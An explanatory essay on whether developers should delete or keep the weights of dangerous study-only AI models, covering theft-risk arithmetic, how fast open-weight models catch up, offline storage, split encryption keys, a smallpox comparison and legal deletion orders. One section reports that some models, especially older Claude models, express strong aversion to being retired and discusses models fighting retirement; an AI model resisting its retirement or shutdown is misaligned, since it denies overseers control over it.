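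The best reason to keep a dangerous model is probably that the original could help defenders if a copy is stolen. The more harm the stolen copy could do, the more useful the original might be, though this depends on the kind of harm. Defenders could use the original to find and fix the security flaws that the stolen copy would find. It would help much less against a pathogen that somebody had already made.

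The cost of training is a weaker reason to keep the weights. A developer can reuse a base model, as OpenAI plans to do with that of GPT-6.1 Astra, but such a model still has a commercial use and isn't kept only for study. For other models, the saving shrinks quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computing every eight months, a developer could match the capabilities of a $78 million model for about $10 million two years later, assuming that computing costs the same. The new model could replace the old one in a product, but researchers couldn't use it to check findings about the old one.

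### Whether developers owe anything to the model

The researchers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have proposed storing advanced AI systems so that people could later revive them and treat them better. Anthropic similarly says that preserving models avoids permanently ruling out future options. This argument requires only some chance that today's models have feelings and a low cost of storage.

Storing dangerous weights, though, creates a risk of theft, which is a much greater concern than the price of a drive and falls mostly on other people. *Model weight preservation*, an essay in the newsletter *Meditations on Digital Minds*, praises Anthropic's commitments as a precedent but argues that the case for preservation as a direct benefit to models is weaker than it may first seem. One difficulty is that a stored model isn't running. If a model has experiences, it presumably has them while it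 processes text, so storage does nothing for it unless somebody revives it. People may never revive a model they locked away for being dangerous.

Some people think storing the weights is not enough. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue that retiring a language model is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and restricts future options too early. Fiora Starlight (2026), writing for Anima Labs, a small research group Tessera and Janus founded, reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many models, especially older Claude models, express strong aversion to their retirement, while newer ones express less. Starlight suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

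Such answers are hard to interpret because the way developers train a model influences how it talks about itself. Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias the answers in its own retirement interviews. A study-only model that has only learned to predict text would be even harder to interview, since it would continue the conversation with whatever text seemed likely to come next, which could be an objection to deletion or an acceptance of it.

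Häggström thinks the welfare argument warrants some precaution, but he rejects preserving weights so that models won't fight their retirement. In his view, a developer that adopts a policy for fear of angering an AI should never have built that AI. The developer of a study-only model can also prevent a fight more reliably by not connecting the model to anything it could act on.

### How much of the risk deletion removes

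Suppose that thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of getting a stored model's weights. This figure is invented because nobody has measured the real one. The chance of at least one theft over ten years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, so a risk that looks small for one year becomes serious if the developer keeps the weights for a long time.

But a theft in the tenth year would probably do less harm than one in the first, because many other people would have equally good models by then. Let *H* be the harm from a theft at the start, and suppose that it halves each year. The calculation runs as follows:

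1. The expected harm in the first year is 0.02 × *H*.
2. A first theft can happen in the second year only if none happened in the first, and it would do half the harm. The expected harm is therefore 0.98 × 0.02 × *H*/2, which is 0.49 times the first year's figure.
3. Each later year's figure is again 0.49 times the one before, and the ten years add up to about 0.039*H*.

The first year accounts for 51 per cent of that total, so deleting the weights after a year of study would prevent only 49 per cent of the expected harm. Waiting five years would reduce that to less than 3 per cent. The benefit might be smaller still, since weights are probably easier to steal while researchers are using them than when they are in storage.

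Deleting the weights after one year avoids about 0.019*H* of expected harm. If *H* were $10 billion, that would be roughly $190 million, and the developer should keep the weights only if future research and other uses were worth more than that to everyone. If *H* were $100 million, the avoided harm would be $1.9 million, and a fairly modest research project could justify keeping them.

The result also depends on how quickly the harm falls.

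| How the harm from a theft changes | Share of ten-year expected harm that deletion after one year removes |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 89% |
| Halves every year | 49% |
| Halves every four months | 12% |
| Stays the same for 28 months, then disappears | 57% |

### How quickly other models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026, measured on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. If a withheld model is only about as good as the products on sale, yearly halving is probably too slow, because anyone could download an equally capable model within months. Deleting the weights after a year would then achieve very little.

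Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead was no longer statistically significant. When it required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

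Open-weight models trail closed ones by a similar margin in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Criminals can already download its successor, GLM-5.3, for free and use it to turn published security fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that the model did this with fixes for the Firefox browser before they had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

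These lags support a fall at least as fast as yearly halving for a model that starts level with the products on sale. They are a poor guide to a model withheld because it was far ahead. Epoch can't score models that nobody outside the company can test, which it gives as another reason its estimate may be low. If a study-only model were two years ahead of anything on sale, open-weight models would need about 28 months to match it (the last case in the table).

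A lead that long seems unlikely at present. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in November 2026, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. But a model could be only slightly ahead overall and much further ahead in one dangerous skill, which a general index would not show.

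The halving assumption would also fail if other developers stopped catching up. In the same essay, Amodei called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If governments did this effectively, perhaps no one would publish an open-weight model with the dangerous ability. A stolen copy of the withheld model would then stay valuable for years, which would strengthen the case for deletion.

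### Offline storage and divided keys

A reader of Häggström's essay proposed moving a dangerous model to an offline, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could examine it for a while, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion. Being offline would keep out intruders who work over a network, but not an insider with access to the room or a state prepared to break in. The weights would also be more exposed whenever researchers loaded them onto chips for a new experiment, so the developer would again need the limits and checks it used during the original study.

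Even so, offline storage could provide most of the benefit of deletion. Suppose that moving the weights offline after a year cut the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, another invented figure. Total expected harm would fall from 0.039*H* to 0.022*H*, compared with 0.020*H* under deletion. Storage would achieve about 90 per cent of deletion's reduction in harm and leave the weights available for research.

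Encryption can also prevent any one person from reading the stored file. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for dividing a key among several people. To let any three out of five holders restore the key:

1. The developer treats the key as a number *s* and picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*.
2. It uses them to define a curve, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², and keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime number.
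3. It gives the five holders one value each, from *f*(1) to *f*(5), and destroys the key.

Anyone with three values can work out the curve, and therefore *s*, its value at zero. Two dishonest holders learn nothing about the key, because their two values are consistent with every possible *s*.

If each of the five holders independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving up a share to a thief, the chance of a thief getting three or more would be about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. This assumes independence, but five employees of one company have the same managers, offices and computer systems. Giving some shares to a university or a government institute would make the holders more independent and stop the company from quietly reviving the model on its own. Losing too many shares would accidentally destroy the weights, and once three holders combine their shares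 to run the model, dividing the weights no longer protects them.

A company that keeps weights for as long as it exists also has to guard them for that long. Attackers' tools keep improving, so protection that was good enough when a model went into storage may not be good enough ten years later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect weights better.

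### The comparison with smallpox

Another person who replied to Häggström compared dangerous weights to the last samples of smallpox virus. They suggested etching the weights on quartz glass, encrypting them and burying them under heavy stone, since researchers may still need misaligned models to understand how such models come about. Häggström agreed that this could make sense in some circumstances, but he objected that a promise made in advance would distort the decision, which people should make by weighing the benefits and dangers at the time.

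The deletion of weights could be postponed for as long as somebody could name a use for them, as has happened with the destruction of smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories gave up or destroyed their samples until only two official stocks remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. The organisation planned to have those destroyed by the end of 1993, but its member states have repeatedly postponed this, largely because some researchers wanted live virus for work on drugs, tests and vaccines.

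The smallpox stocks also show how easily people lose track of copies. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, which was not one of the two official sites. Weights are easier to forget than vials because an automatic backup can copy them without anyone deciding to keep them.

The comparison with smallpox fails on timing. Routine smallpox vaccination ended decades ago, so fewer people are immune each year and an escape would do more harm the later it happened. Weights usually become less dangerous as other models catch up, so deleting them late is less useful. The World Health Organization also inspects both laboratories that hold the virus, while nobody inspects companies' stored weights in that way. The quartz under the stone would be of little use to researchers, like Gordon and Loeb's computer buried in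 concrete.

### Setting a date, or keeping only the results

A fixed promise to delete has the same defect that Häggström saw in the promise to preserve, because a developer can't know in advance what it will need. A fixed review date is more flexible, especially if the developer then deletes the weights unless someone makes a case for keeping them. That person could be required to name the experiments that need the weights and to persuade somebody outside the project. The law may also delay deletion, since a company facing a lawsuit or an investigation generally has to keep relevant evidence.

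The review should take place soon after the study ends, while deletion would still prevent much of the expected harm. It should focus on the ability that made the model dangerous. If an open-weight model already has that ability, deletion gains little, and the developer can keep the weights for research at little risk. Deletion would do the most good when no other model has the ability, but it would also leave researchers without a model in which to study it.

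A developer could also delete the weights and keep only the results, such as measurements, experimental code and written conclusions. People can learn a great deal from records, as the investigators of OpenAI's agents did, but nobody can run a new experiment on a deleted model. The developer also has to be careful about which records it keeps, because someone could use a large archive of the model's answers to distil it, and a large archive of activations might reveal its weights.

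### Why deletion is hard to prove

A company can prove that it has a model's weights to an auditor who holds a reference copy. The auditor sends a random number, and the company returns a fingerprint calculated from the number and the weights, which it couldn't do without the weights. No similar test can prove that a company doesn't have the weights, because a company that had kept a copy could refuse to use it. Outsiders can only judge how carefully the company searched for copies and destroyed them.

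An honest company may miss some copies when it deletes a model's weights, as OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint of its prototype. Besides the finished weights, a study may leave earlier checkpoints, backups, compressed versions and copies that researchers altered for experiments. If there were 30 copies and staff had a 1 per cent chance of overlooking each one, the chance that at least one survived would be 26 per cent. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory's duty to secure a model ends once it has securely deleted the weights, so a company that overlooked a copy might stop guarding it.

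Ordinary deletion often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, and the data can stay on the drive until something overwrites it. A better method is to encrypt every saved copy from the first checkpoint onwards, then destroy the key when study ends. This makes all the encrypted copies useless, including forgotten backups. It fails if anyone kept another copy of the key or saved the weights unencrypted, which researchers could do by accident because the weights must be decrypted to run the model. A developer has to prepare for deletion before training starts, by listing every copy and keeping the keys in hardware they can't be copied from. An outside witness could then watch the developer destroy that hardware, but couldn't rule out a copy that nobody had listed.

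### What counts as a copy, and what deletion costs

Deciding what to do with models derived from the original is harder. A version that a researcher retrained slightly is almost as dangerous as the original, so deleting only one of them would do little to reduce the risk. A product distilled from the original has some of its abilities, perhaps including the dangerous ones. A dictionary of features describes patterns inside the model but can't run on its own.

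American regulators have already written rules for a related problem. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces orders to delete models back to 2019, when the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued one against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The commission's orders require a company that obtained or used data illegally to delete any work product that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data, including algorithms.

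Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that this wording can make the penalty grossly disproportionate. A company might have to destroy a huge model because a tiny fraction of its training data was illegal, even if that fraction added nothing to the model's value and caused no harm. A small lawsuit could threaten a company's most valuable asset. He considers the commission's orders so far plausibly reasonable, but when he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute limited it.

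A developer should lose less by deleting a study-only model, because no customers depend on it. It would lose much more if the rule covered everything that came from the model "in part", because a developer that had reused the base model in a product would have to delete the product too. If the rule covered only the original file, the developer would lose little, but the retrained versions would remain. It would make more sense to delete every file from which someone could recover the dangerous ability, although the developer would have to test each derived model to identify those files.

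Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the defendant was, how much hardship keeping or deleting the weights would cause both sides and third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Culpability has little bearing on a study-only model that the developer trained legally. The other two considerations apply well, since outsiders would bear most of the harm from a theft and offline storage is an obvious narrower remedy. If storage prevented 90 per cent of the harm that deletion would prevent, a court using this test would have reason to order deletion mainly when the possible harm was enormous, or when it didn't trust the developer to guard the weights.
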